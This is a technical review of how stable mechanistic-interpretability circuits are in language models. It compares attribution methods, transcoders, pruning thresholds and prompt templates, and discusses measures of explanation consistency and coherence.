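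The same blocks also recur across tasks. Under EAP-IG, the coarse circuits for different tasks had an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.56. In the Gemma models, the index ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean expressions and indirect objects were identical. Neuron circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 0.19, except for those for the two sets of science questions.

In Llama 3.2 3B, Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that belonged to all six task circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Another attended to whatever the task was about, such as the digits in an addition problem or the names in an indirect object sentence. These components look general-purpose. Li and Subramani allow that models may really reuse the same operations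 for many purposes, which would make the overlap a fact about the model and worth studying. But the overlap still wouldn't explain how the model does addition in particular.

Measurements made during the training of another model, OLMo-2-1B, add to the doubt. At a 95% threshold, reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44–67% depending on the task, and then declined. For most of the main training run, the model's accuracy was near chance on addition, the colour questions and both sets of science questions. So circuits agreed most when the model could hardly do four of the six tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agreement reflects a settled way of solving them.

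Low agreement can also be misleading. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and the features were about as specific to their tasks as neurons were. On the indirect object task, 256 features recurred in at least half of the circuits. Ablating them left the model's accuracy at 100%. But ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, making the name over 100,000 times less likely.

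Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The comparison is slightly uneven because each prompt's own set contains many more features than the shared set. Still, if they are right, a consensus circuit for this task, which keeps only the shared features, leaves out the ones that produce the answer.

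### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether features are general enough to recur. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and checked whether any feature was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Each feature they looked at was active on only some of the prompts.

Prompts can share features even when reuse is zero. Suppose one feature is active on prompts 1–8, a second on prompts 5–12, and a third on prompts 1–4 and 9–12. Any two prompts share at least one feature, but no feature is active on all twelve. Reuse is therefore zero at a 100% threshold and 100% at a 50% threshold.

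Ameisen and colleagues attribute the result to feature splitting, in which an auxiliary network learns several narrow features where a person would expect a single general one. Each narrow feature may still represent something real, such as a particular kind of context that calls for "during". Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew, so training a larger transcoder could by itself make explanations agree less. In Gemma 2 2B, however, Li and Subramani found that with autoencoders four times as large, reuse stayed the same on two of the three tasks they checked and fell slightly on the third.

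Grouping related features by hand, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their attribution graphs, has the opposite effect. If someone puts every feature that promotes "during" into a single group, all twelve explanations may contain that group. The grouping may be a good one, but the agreement isn't evidence for it, because the grouping produced the agreement.

### Same explanation, different prediction

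None of these measures can detect a contradiction, because two circuits that share no components may both be correct. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the circuits are correct. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, instead compare explanations with predictions. They call a method consistent if inputs that receive the same explanation also receive the same prediction.

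Their example is a classifier that names the type of landscape in a photograph. If it labels one image "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra", then other images with that explanation should also get the label "savannah". The consistency of the explanation for an image x is the probability that this holds for a random image x′ with the same explanation:

consistency(x) = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

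Here f is the predicted label and e is the explanation. Suppose 100 images receive the zebra explanation, and the classifier labels 90 of them "savannah" and 10 "rainforest". Consistency is 0.9 for each "savannah" image and 0.1 for each "rainforest" image, so the average over all 100 images is 0.82.

A companion measure, sufficiency, covers every image that contains a zebra, even those given a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree". It is closer to what an auditor would want to know because it also tests an explanation on inputs other than the ones it was written for.

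Dasgupta and colleagues tried both measures on a film review classifier, using highlighted words as explanations. Highlighting the word with the largest weight in the classifier gave an estimated consistency of 0.69, while always highlighting the first word gave 0.37, so the measure can distinguish an informed explanation from an arbitrary one. But highlighting the entire review gave an estimate of 0, although its true consistency is 1, because no two reviews were identical and the estimator gives a score of 0 to any explanation that occurs only once.

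Dasgupta and colleagues prove that when every explanation is different, a perfectly consistent method and one with a consistency of only 0.5 can look the same on any finite sample, so a better estimator would not help. Attribution graphs would have this problem, since a graph with dozens of features and their exact strengths will hardly ever occur twice. One has to simplify the explanations first, and the estimated consistency then depends on how one simplifies them. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input's features, is perfectly consistent by design, but its estimated consistency on a dataset about people's incomes was 0.02. Rounding the scores raised that estimate to 0.95, while the same rounding left the estimate for a chess dataset at zero.

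The scores also depend on which inputs people use. Dasgupta and colleagues remark that an explanation of an animal classifier can leave out marsupials in North America but not in Australia. So a high score on ordinary prompts is weak evidence about rare ones.

Circuits raise another difficulty. GPT-2 small could use the same heads to answer "Mary" for one sentence and "John" for another. Taken literally, the measure would count this as inconsistent, although a good explanation should describe a procedure that works for any name. The measure suits explanations that name the property of the input that decided the answer, rather than those that only list components.

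Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, apply a similar idea to several networks. They train image classifiers on different parts of a dataset and compare their explanations of the same image. They count it as an inconsistency when one classifier is right and another is wrong but their explanations are nearly the same. They avoid comparing explanations across images, because two heat maps can highlight the same pixels for different reasons, or different pixels because the same object has moved. Their measure therefore does not test whether one network's explanations of different inputs are compatible.

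### When two rules conflict

Explanations in the form of rules can be checked for conflicts without running the network. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023), in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, give the example of a bank. The explanation for one customer is that the bank grants the loan because the customer is 45 or younger. The explanation for another is that the bank refuses the loan because the customer's salary is at most 50,000. A 30-year-old who earns 40,000 satisfies both rules, and the bank cannot both grant and refuse the loan, so at least one rule is false as it stands. A set of explanations is coherent if no possible input satisfies two rules with different outcomes.

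This test can catch the mistake of reading a local explanation as a general one. For the network that outputs the larger of x1 and x2, someone might explain the output at (3, 1) with the rule "if x1 is 3, the output is 3", and the output at (1, 5) with "if x2 is 5, the output is 5". The rules conflict because both apply to the input (3, 5) but give different outputs. Adding the missing conditions removes the conflict, since "if x1 is 3 and x2 is at most 3, the output is 3" doesn't apply when x2 is 5.

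However, coherence is hard to guarantee. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier consider methods that look for the shortest rules that fit a sample of cases. They prove that no such method can always explain every case in the sample and also keep its explanations coherent. A short rule may fit all the sampled cases but fail on one outside the sample.

Explanations can be made coherent by allowing longer rules, but longer rules are less informative. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024) uses a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features each. The shortest explanation for classifying an antelope as a mammal is that it gives milk, and the shortest for classifying a crow as a bird is that it has feathers. No animal in the dataset has both features, but the rules still conflict because they don't exclude such an animal and would classify it as both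 a mammal and a bird. One method that avoids all such conflicts needs 14 of the 16 features to explain the antelope. Listing all 16 is always coherent but gives no information beyond the case itself. A second method fits a decision tree to the sample and explains the tree. This gives shorter coherent rules, but they are guaranteed to hold only for the tree and may be wrong about the original classifier outside the sample.

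A conflict between two rules over a feathered animal that gives milk probably doesn't matter to a zoo. An auditor has more reason to care, because a model may behave differently in combinations of circumstances that nobody has sampled, and the conflict identifies a combination worth testing.

The coherence test also compares only rules with different outcomes. The larger-of-two network returns 3 at both (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the rules "if x1 is 3, the output is 3" and "if x2 is 3, the output is 3" pass. Both rules are false in general, because the network returns 5 at (3, 5) and (5, 3), but finding this out requires running the network on those inputs.

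## Why one input can have several explanations

If the explanations of two prompts share few components, this is evidence that the model processed the prompts differently only if two explanations of the same prompt would share more. Explanations of the same prompt can vary because redundancy in the network can make several of them true at once, and because researchers make different choices before running a method. This variation is not random error in the usual sense, since most methods return the same circuit each time someone runs them on one prompt with the same settings.

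### Two components, either of which is enough

Suppose two components, a and b, feed the output

y = min(1, a + b)

and both equal 1 on some input. The output is 1. It stays at 1 if a researcher removes either component, and drops to 0 only if both are gone.

Someone looking for a small circuit might remove components one at a time and discard each one whose removal leaves the output unchanged. If they start with a, they discard it, find that the output now depends on b, and report {b}, but if they start with b, they report {a}. Each circuit reproduces the output perfectly, and the Jaccard index of the two is 0.

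Attribution scores lead to two more explanations. Since a + b is well above the cap, a small change in either component has no effect, so a score based on the gradient at this input is zero for both. EAP-IG averages the gradient along the path from the corrupted input to this one. If a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each component gets a score of 0.5. The explanations for this input so far are {a}, {b}, {a, b} and the empty set.

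These answers needn't contradict each other, because a and b are each enough to produce the output. But a reader could easily take the circuit {a} to mean that removing a would change the output, which is false. A list of components alone doesn't show which claim its author is making. Real models have this kind of redundancy too. In GPT-2 small, for example, other heads took over when the name movers were ablated.

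### Every explanation of a very small network

In a small enough network, researchers can list the possible explanations instead of searching for one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They wanted to know whether only one explanation would pass the field's usual tests, or whether several would pass despite proposing different algorithms or different locations in the network.

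Of all the possible sub-networks, 85 computed XOR without error when run by themselves. Each of these circuits could be read as a set of logic gates in an average of 535.8 different ways, which makes 45,543 readings in all.

Even a single neuron can be read as more than one logic gate. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activity is 0, 1 or 2. To read it as a gate, we have to choose which levels count as "on". The neuron computes OR if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and AND if it is between 1 and 2. Both readings fit all of its activity, and the possible combinations of readings multiply across a circuit. Some of this ambiguity comes from insisting on yes-or-no gates, since we can say that this neuron counts its active inputs without choosing a cut-off.

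Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that might implement them. They counted a match only if intervening on a value inside the network affected the output exactly as changing the corresponding value in the algorithm would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even a test based on interventions did not narrow the explanations to one.

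All these explanations hold for every input to XOR, so they also hold for any single input. An explanation of one input only has to hold for that input, so at least as many explanations will fit.

The number of readings also grew quickly with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, which suggests that networks trained on more tasks have less room for alternatives. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a language model, so it is unclear how far these results apply to one.

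In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That is reasonable for someone who will use the network only in conditions they have tested, but explanations that give the same predictions on every test so far may give different ones in untested conditions.

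### The choice of attribution method

Before this problem arose with circuits, which explain an output using parts of the network, researchers found a similar one with feature attributions, which score parts of the input. Krishna and colleagues studied disagreement among feature attributions in 2022.

The second attribution method in Li and Subramani's study is relevance patching, or RelP. It works like EAP-IG but replaces the gradient with a signal passed backwards through the network under a rule that keeps the total credit constant from layer to layer. Both methods are reasonable ways to estimate what patching would do.

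The two methods pick quite different components. For the same model and task, their consensus circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks, and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56 for heads and MLP blocks, so switching the method changed a circuit more than switching the task, for example from addition to science questions.

These figures compare circuits for whole tasks. For single examples, Li and Subramani report an average rank correlation of 0.36 between the two methods' rankings of components, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Like EAP-IG, RelP was still fairly consistent from one example to the next at the coarser scale, with a median reuse of 78.4%. Each method may have its own steady bias. For instance, EAP-IG drew more on early layers than RelP did.

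Either method can still be useful for comparing prompts, provided that the same method explains both prompts. But the disagreement makes claims about particular components less secure than claims that hold under both methods, such as the contrast between coarse and fine circuits.

### The choice of transcoder

Attribution graphs depend on the auxiliary network that supplies their features. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a set of per-layer transcoders, each of which imitates the MLP block of a single layer. In graphs of the same prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

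For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph includes a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph reduces this path to features in layer 1, because a cross-layer feature can write directly to all later layers. This makes the graph easier to read and lowers the risk that one missing feature will stop the researcher from tracing the path further back.

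But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through the layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this chain. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model itself works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism.

Here the two explanations may really contradict each other, because they seem to predict different results for the same intervention. Suppressing the Denmark features in a middle layer should weaken the Copenhagen features in later layers if the reinforcement is real, but not if early Copenhagen features produce the whole effect directly. This experiment could decide between the explanations, but counting shared nodes could not, because the two graphs are built from different features.

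### Where to prune

Even with the prompt, model and transcoder all fixed, a researcher has to decide how much of the graph to keep. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph of one acronym prompt at four thresholds. Completeness measures how much of the influence on the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph, as opposed to errors and pruned nodes:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
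|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Because pruning removes the least influential parts first, the smallest graph should lie entirely inside the largest. Their Jaccard index would then be 27/236, or 0.11, even though the graphs don't disagree.

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, turns this arbitrariness into a measurement. The method prunes one prompt's graph in several ways and gives each edge e a stability score:

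s(e) = (number of prunings that keep e) / (number of prunings)

Edges with a score of 1 form the core. Parekh calls edges contingent if they survive at least half of the prunings but not all, and calls the rest noise.

The prunings have to differ in more than strictness. If each is a stricter version of the one before, every edge in the strictest graph also appears in the others, so the "consensus" is just the strictest graph. This happened on all 50 Gemma 2 2B prompts that Parekh tried. Setting separate thresholds for nodes and edges, and combining each node threshold with each edge threshold, solved the problem because one pruning could keep few nodes but many of their edges while another did the reverse. Nine such prunings of the same graph had an average overlap of only 0.33 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.35 in Llama 3.2 1B.

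A researcher who pruned the graphs of two prompts in different ways could therefore learn little about the prompts from an overlap of 0.33 between the graphs. Using one threshold for both removes that problem, but the result may still depend on the threshold. It would be safer to prune both graphs in all nine ways and check whether the difference between the prompts persists.

The core was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the prunings, yet by Parekh's measure it kept 81% of the total influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama. The measure isn't very demanding, because the core scored higher than an equal number of random edges on only 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts. A patching experiment on 20 prompts gives better evidence. Parekh copied the activity of the core's nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was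 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes of matched influence.

Copying all the nodes that survived at least one pruning gave a shift of 34.2, so much of the effect lay outside the core, and "noise" may be too harsh a label for what the core omits. The score also measures only stability under changes of threshold, so a false feature introduced by the transcoder can survive every pruning.

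### Variation in the scores themselves

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) traces how variation enters at each stage of finding a circuit. For one prompt, one corrupted version of it and one connection, a researcher can compute the exact effect of patching by running the model with and without the patch, so no statistical estimation is needed.

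A connection's effect varies between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effects was often close to half their mean. When Méloux and colleagues estimated the same effects with EAP, the simpler method that uses a single gradient, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Some of the difference between two prompts' circuits must therefore come from estimation error. Calculating exact effects takes a lot of compute, so the comparison covers only GPT-2 small and two tasks.

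The explanation also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, the circuit they found changed with the strength of the noise. They point out that changing the strength changes the question, because different components may carry the effects of small and large disturbances.

A circuit that covers a whole task can also vary with the sample of prompts used to find it. Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped each dataset 100 times, picking examples at random with repeats, and extracted a circuit with EAP-IG each time. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.561. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which only one of the eight combinations of model and task in their results reached.

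Circuits were more stable across newly generated datasets (an index of 0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799) than across bootstrap resamples (0.561). This is surprising, because one would expect new examples to change a circuit more than resampling the old ones. The bootstrap circuits were also much worse at reproducing the model. For Llama 3.2 1B on the indirect object task, they gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. The two experiments probably differed in more than how the examples were drawn, so 0.561 may overstate the effect of resampling.

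The last source is the method's settings. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. On the task of completing a range of years with a later year, six of the seven resulting circuits did about equally well, disagreeing with the model on 19–20% of prompts. Yet two of these six, with 10 and 28 connections, shared only three, which gives an index of 0.086. The maximum for circuits of those sizes is 0.36. On the indirect object task the index fell as low as 0.071, but those circuits had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Because they barely work, their low overlap is not strong evidence that the model has several good explanations.

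Méloux and colleagues distinguish this kind of instability from the result of the XOR search. That search was exhaustive and still found several explanations that fit the network, so more data would not have helped. Instability in a language model's circuits could have the same cause, or it could come from small samples and rough estimates, which better methods might fix.

### How much a better estimate helps

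Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, try to improve the estimate. They argue that EAP-IG should not give every step between the corrupted and original inputs the same weight when it averages gradients, because the component's activity may change much more in some steps than in others. Their method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), weights each gradient by how much the activity changes in that step.

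Their proof includes an example with two components that contribute separately to the output. Over three steps, the activity of the first rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the output responds at rates of 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or about 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average rate of 2/3 and gets about 1.11. The second component rises by 1 in each step, with a rate of 1/3 throughout, so its true effect and its EAP-IG score are both 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first component higher, although the second has the larger effect. CEAP gives about 0.67 and 1, which match the true effects. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks contributions correctly when they add up, as they do in the residual stream at any one point.

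The stability test compared circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 10,000, for four models and three tasks. It kept each template separate because templates have effects of their own. Across samples, CEAP's circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG's in many cases and about as much in the others. So part of the instability under resampling comes from the estimate, but improving the estimate did not consistently make the circuits more faithful to the model.

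Wu and colleagues also help explain why the faithfulness ratio can take extreme values on single prompts. For one prompt in GPT-2 small, the ratio for a circuit of 31 connections missed its ideal value of 1 by only 0.267, but adding more connections raised the error to about 80. They trace most such extremes to prompts on which the full model barely responds to the corruption. The ratio then divides by a number close to zero, so a small discrepancy produces a large error.

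### One pair of circuits, two conclusions

After making these choices, a researcher still has to decide how to compare the results. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* isolates that decision using small transformers that predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In a typical problem, the model has proofs of p and of q and must combine them into a proof of "p and q". The rules stay fixed while the names and irrelevant premises vary, so differences between circuits can't come from a change in the task.

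The study mainly compares two trained networks, one ordinary and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. Their circuits share few connections between components, sometimes hardly more than random circuits do, but their ten highest-scoring attention heads overlap heavily. The paper's July 2026 abstract listed the set of selected heads among the results that stay stable.

The revised version qualifies this. Many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule decided which ones made the top ten. Breaking ties at random sharply reduced the overlap. Suppose only five heads in each network stand out and hundreds tie for the other five places. A rule that always takes the first tied heads on the list can then pick the same five for both networks. Even if the heads that stand out are all different, the two top tens will share five of fifteen heads, giving an index of 0.33 that comes from the tie-breaking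 rule and not from any similarity in how the networks prove things.

Other findings held up better. For proofs that combine several rules, the networks needed components beyond those they used for each rule alone. Ablating these extra components in a sparse network lowered its accuracy on the combined proofs but had little effect on its accuracy on single-rule proofs. This result depends less on the choice of overlap measure because it comes from measuring accuracy after ablation.

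### A stable core under a changing edge

One objection, which Méloux and colleagues raise against their own variance study, is that circuits may share the important parts and differ only in marginal connections.

Some of their data support the reply. They extracted 330 circuits from GPT-2 small while varying all the settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections ever appeared in a circuit, so changing the settings only changed which connections were selected from a small pool. But half of those connections appeared in fewer than a tenth of the circuits, and only four appeared in more than 80%. Parekh similarly found that edges that survived all of 25 prunings had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived just one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because pruning keeps edges for their influence.

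A stable core can also be uninformative. Three of the four most frequent connections in GPT-2 small run from one MLP block to another or from an MLP block to the output. Part of this core, like the MLP blocks in Li and Subramani's coarse circuits, may be involved in almost everything the model does.

Redundancy is a harder problem for the reply. In the network y = min(1, a + b), the circuits {a} and {b} share no components, so their core is empty, even though removing both a and b destroys the output. A researcher who kept only what all explanations share would discard both causes. To find them, the researcher would have to keep the unstable parts of the explanations long enough to test removing them together.

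## Different wordings, different circuits

Two prompts that pose the same task can give different circuits because their wording differs, even when the method and all its settings stay the same. Two studies from 2026 measured this using prompt templates, which let the researchers change the wording while keeping the problem the same. Both found that circuits depend on the template. One study therefore explained families of similar prompts instead of whole tasks, and the other concluded that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable.

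### Three models and 3,000 prompts

Franco and colleagues used the indirect object task. Their 15 templates differ mainly in surface wording, such as whether two people "went to" a place or "were commuting to" it. Each template comes in two name orders. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the order ABBA, where A is the indirect object (Mary), B is the subject (John) and the last A is the answer. Swapping the first two names gives BABA. The dataset has 100 prompts for each combination of template and order, or 3,000 in total.

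The researchers traced a circuit with ACC++ for every prompt that the model completed correctly. They recorded each circuit as a set of pairs, each consisting of a connection into an attention head and one of the directions that the head reads. GPT-2 small has 658,944 possible pairs, and an average circuit contains about 224. The distance between two circuits is 1 minus their Jaccard index. The researchers grouped the circuits with average-linkage clustering, which starts with every circuit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average.

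In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, with no clear subgroups by template. Pythia-160M, another small model, had more and smaller clusters, which matched the templates. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits did not clearly separate by name order or template.

An earlier version of the study also measures how alike the circuits within a group are. The table gives the average distance between circuits in the same group, divided by the average distance between all of a model's circuits. A value of 1 means circuits in the group are no more alike than the model's circuits overall.

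| Prompts that share | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order ABBA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The order BABA | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| A template (lowest and highest of 15) | 0.85–0.99 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.94–0.99 |

The values for GPT-2 small are surprisingly high for a model whose circuits split so cleanly. If the average distance between all its circuits were 0.8 (an overlap of 0.20), two BABA circuits would have an average overlap of only 0.23. Clustering can detect a small difference if it is consistent enough, so a clean split doesn't mean the circuits within each family are nearly the same. Some templates also have lower values than either name order, which suggests that surface wording matters in GPT-2 small too, even though the clusters don't show it.

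Part of the distance between templates may come from differences in circuit size. In Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit has 140 pairs for one template and 647 for another. Even if a 140-pair circuit lay entirely inside a 647-pair one, their Jaccard index would be only 0.22.

How similar the circuits look also depends on which parts are compared. When Franco and colleagues compared circuits only by their heads and MLP blocks, circuits from different templates looked more similar. Comparing connections made the clusters sharper, and adding the directions made them sharper still. For different wordings, the models seem to use many of the same components but pass different information between them.

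### What changes between families

To compare families, Franco and colleagues represented each cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in it. This representative circuit always comes from a real prompt, unlike a consensus circuit, which can combine components that never occur together on any prompt. But it describes the other circuits in its cluster only to the extent that they resemble it, so we would probably learn little about Gemma 2 2B from it.

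They then added up the signals that reach each head and compared the totals between the two representatives for GPT-2 small. Many heads received similar signals in both. The main exception was head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers that copy the answer to the output. At the final "to", the signals it received in the two circuits pointed in partly opposite directions.

The BABA representative comes from the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at "to", which leads the name mover to attend to "Kelly" and copy it. This mechanism can't work for the ABBA representative, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", because the right answer is the first name. There the name mover depends on vaguer signals about parallel or repeated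 structure. The same head copies the name in both families, but different information determines which name it copies.

This account is less secure than the clustering because it compares only one prompt from each family. It also relies on descriptions of the signals that a language model wrote after reading texts in which each signal was strong. In a larger test of such descriptions, Franco and colleagues asked a second model to judge whether each description fitted these texts better than random ones. The model judged that it did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. A more direct test would remove the "second item" signal from many prompts. If the account is right, this should hurt performance on BABA much more than on ABBA.

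In Pythia-160M, the amount of substitution varies across pairs of templates. For example, one template ends with "decided to give it to", and another repeats the object's name in place of "it". Their representatives use closely matching signals, though some heads differ. Other pairs have little in common, even where heads play the same role.

The researchers also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese for mGPT, a multilingual model. Its circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. The components were largely the same across languages, but some signals were specific to one language. Circuits were more alike for languages with similar syntax (a correlation of 0.83). This suggests that the distances between circuits reflect more than tracing errors, but the correlation comes from only six pairs of languages, and related languages also have similar words.

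### Subject–verb agreement

Wu and colleagues studied three tasks, of which subject–verb agreement gave the clearest result. After "The book on the table", for example, the model should prefer a singular verb. They scored connections with CEAP and found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from different templates. They made the circuits large enough that, on average, faithfulness was within 0.2 of the ideal value of 1.

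In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. A second analysis ranked all the model's connections by importance for each prompt, and the prompts again fell into two groups. The split therefore doesn't depend on the cutoff used to decide which connections belong to a circuit.

This difference is much larger than the one between name orders, but it may arise simply because the sentences require different steps. In six of the 15 basic sentence patterns, the last word is the noun that the next verb must agree with, as in "The teachers the parent" (which could continue "likes"). In the others, that noun comes earlier, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and", so attention heads have to carry the information that "senators" is plural to the end. A model could therefore need partly different circuits for the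 two kinds of sentence without having two methods for the same problem.

The results for the other tasks were less clear. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, even circuits with 6,000 connections, about a fifth of the total, did not reach the faithfulness target, so the circuits being compared reproduce the model only roughly. In the third task, the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a later year. The groups of prompts seem to differ only in the decade of the first year, and their circuits mostly form a continuum, so dividing them into families would mean adding boundaries that aren't in the data.

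*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a weaker effect of wording on circuits in models that rate text. When Qwen2.5-7B rated whether one sentence follows from another, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions overlapped 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped only 65–70%, so rewording the instruction had no more effect than using a new sample of examples.

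But renaming the labels that mark the parts of the prompt lowered the overlap by a further 10–25 percentage points. In the worst case, the circuits differed about as much as circuits for two related tasks do.

These circuits average over many examples, which may hide differences between single prompts. The results also fit the idea that wording matters most when it changes where the model has to get its information. A label marks where each sentence is, the order of two names changes which one is the answer, and the position of a noun determines how far the model has to move information about its number. Pythia-160M's sensitivity to small changes in wording is harder to explain this way.

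### Using one sentence's circuit on another

Wu and colleagues are concerned about steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by intervening on the circuit responsible for it. An intervention developed on familiar templates may fail if the model uses a different circuit for an unfamiliar one. To illustrate this, they took two sentences whose circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.126 and tested each circuit on the other sentence. The scores below are the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones:

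| Sentence | Full model | Own circuit | Other sentence's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The second sentence's circuit worked fairly well on the first sentence, even though the two circuits share few connections. When the first sentence's circuit was used on the second sentence, the model scored the wrong verb form above the correct one.

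Wu and colleagues conclude that the borrowed circuit pushed the model in the opposite direction from the one intended, but it may have had almost no effect. In this kind of test, connections outside the circuit keep their activity from a corrupted prompt, here "The teachers the parents". That prompt requires a plural verb, so a circuit that did nothing would also leave the model preferring the plural. The model's score on the corrupted prompt would show which explanation is right, but Wu and colleagues do not report it.

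Either way, the intervention failed, which matters to anyone relying on it. But a single pair of sentences can't show how often such failures happen. Wu and colleagues suggest using the overlap between templates' circuits to judge how far to trust an intervention. This is a sensible precaution, though their own example shows that a circuit can transfer despite low overlap.

### Does sparse training help?

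One possible remedy is to train models to use a single circuit for all wordings. Sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to zero, makes task circuits smaller. Wu and colleagues wondered whether it does so by merging the circuits for different templates.

They tested this on existing models for Python code, with two tasks. In one, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the other, it has to predict what follows the keywords "else" and "elif". The researchers compared circuits made up of about 5.2% of each model's connections, for which chance overlap would be about 0.03. The table shows the average overlap between circuits from different templates:

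| Model | Quotation marks | "else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The sparse model with 3.7 million nonzero weights is the fairest comparison because its prediction error is closest to the ordinary model's. The sparse model's templates shared no more of their circuits than the ordinary model's did.

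Among the sparse models, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did circuits for the two different tasks. With fewer connections, a model may have to use the same ones for many purposes, which would raise the overlap without merging the methods it uses for different templates. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the overlap rose for this reason or because the methods merged.

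They also tested models in which only a fraction of the activity at each step can be nonzero. Templates overlapped less in these models, down to 0.21 for quotation marks. This result is harder to interpret because such models switch components on and off abruptly, and CEAP doesn't capture the effects of those changes.

All these overlaps are well above chance, whereas the two groups of agreement circuits in GPT-2 small shared almost nothing. Different templates use different circuits in both cases, but the agreement circuits differ much more.

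### Families of prompts or no complete circuit

Franco and colleagues respond to these differences by treating each family of prompts as the unit of explanation and describing it by its representative circuit. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a circuit that covers a whole task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways and the phrasing affects the circuit. They call finding such a circuit "impossible" in their conference abstract, but write that it "may be challenging" in a longer version of the paper.

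The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because a task can have unlimited templates without having unlimited circuits. The agreement prompts came from many templates but formed two main groups in GPT-2 small, as did the indirect object prompts. If the number of groups stops growing as templates are added, a short list of circuits could cover a task. If each new template adds a group, as the results for Pythia-160M might suggest, no list would be complete. Neither study reports how the number of groups grows with the number of templates.

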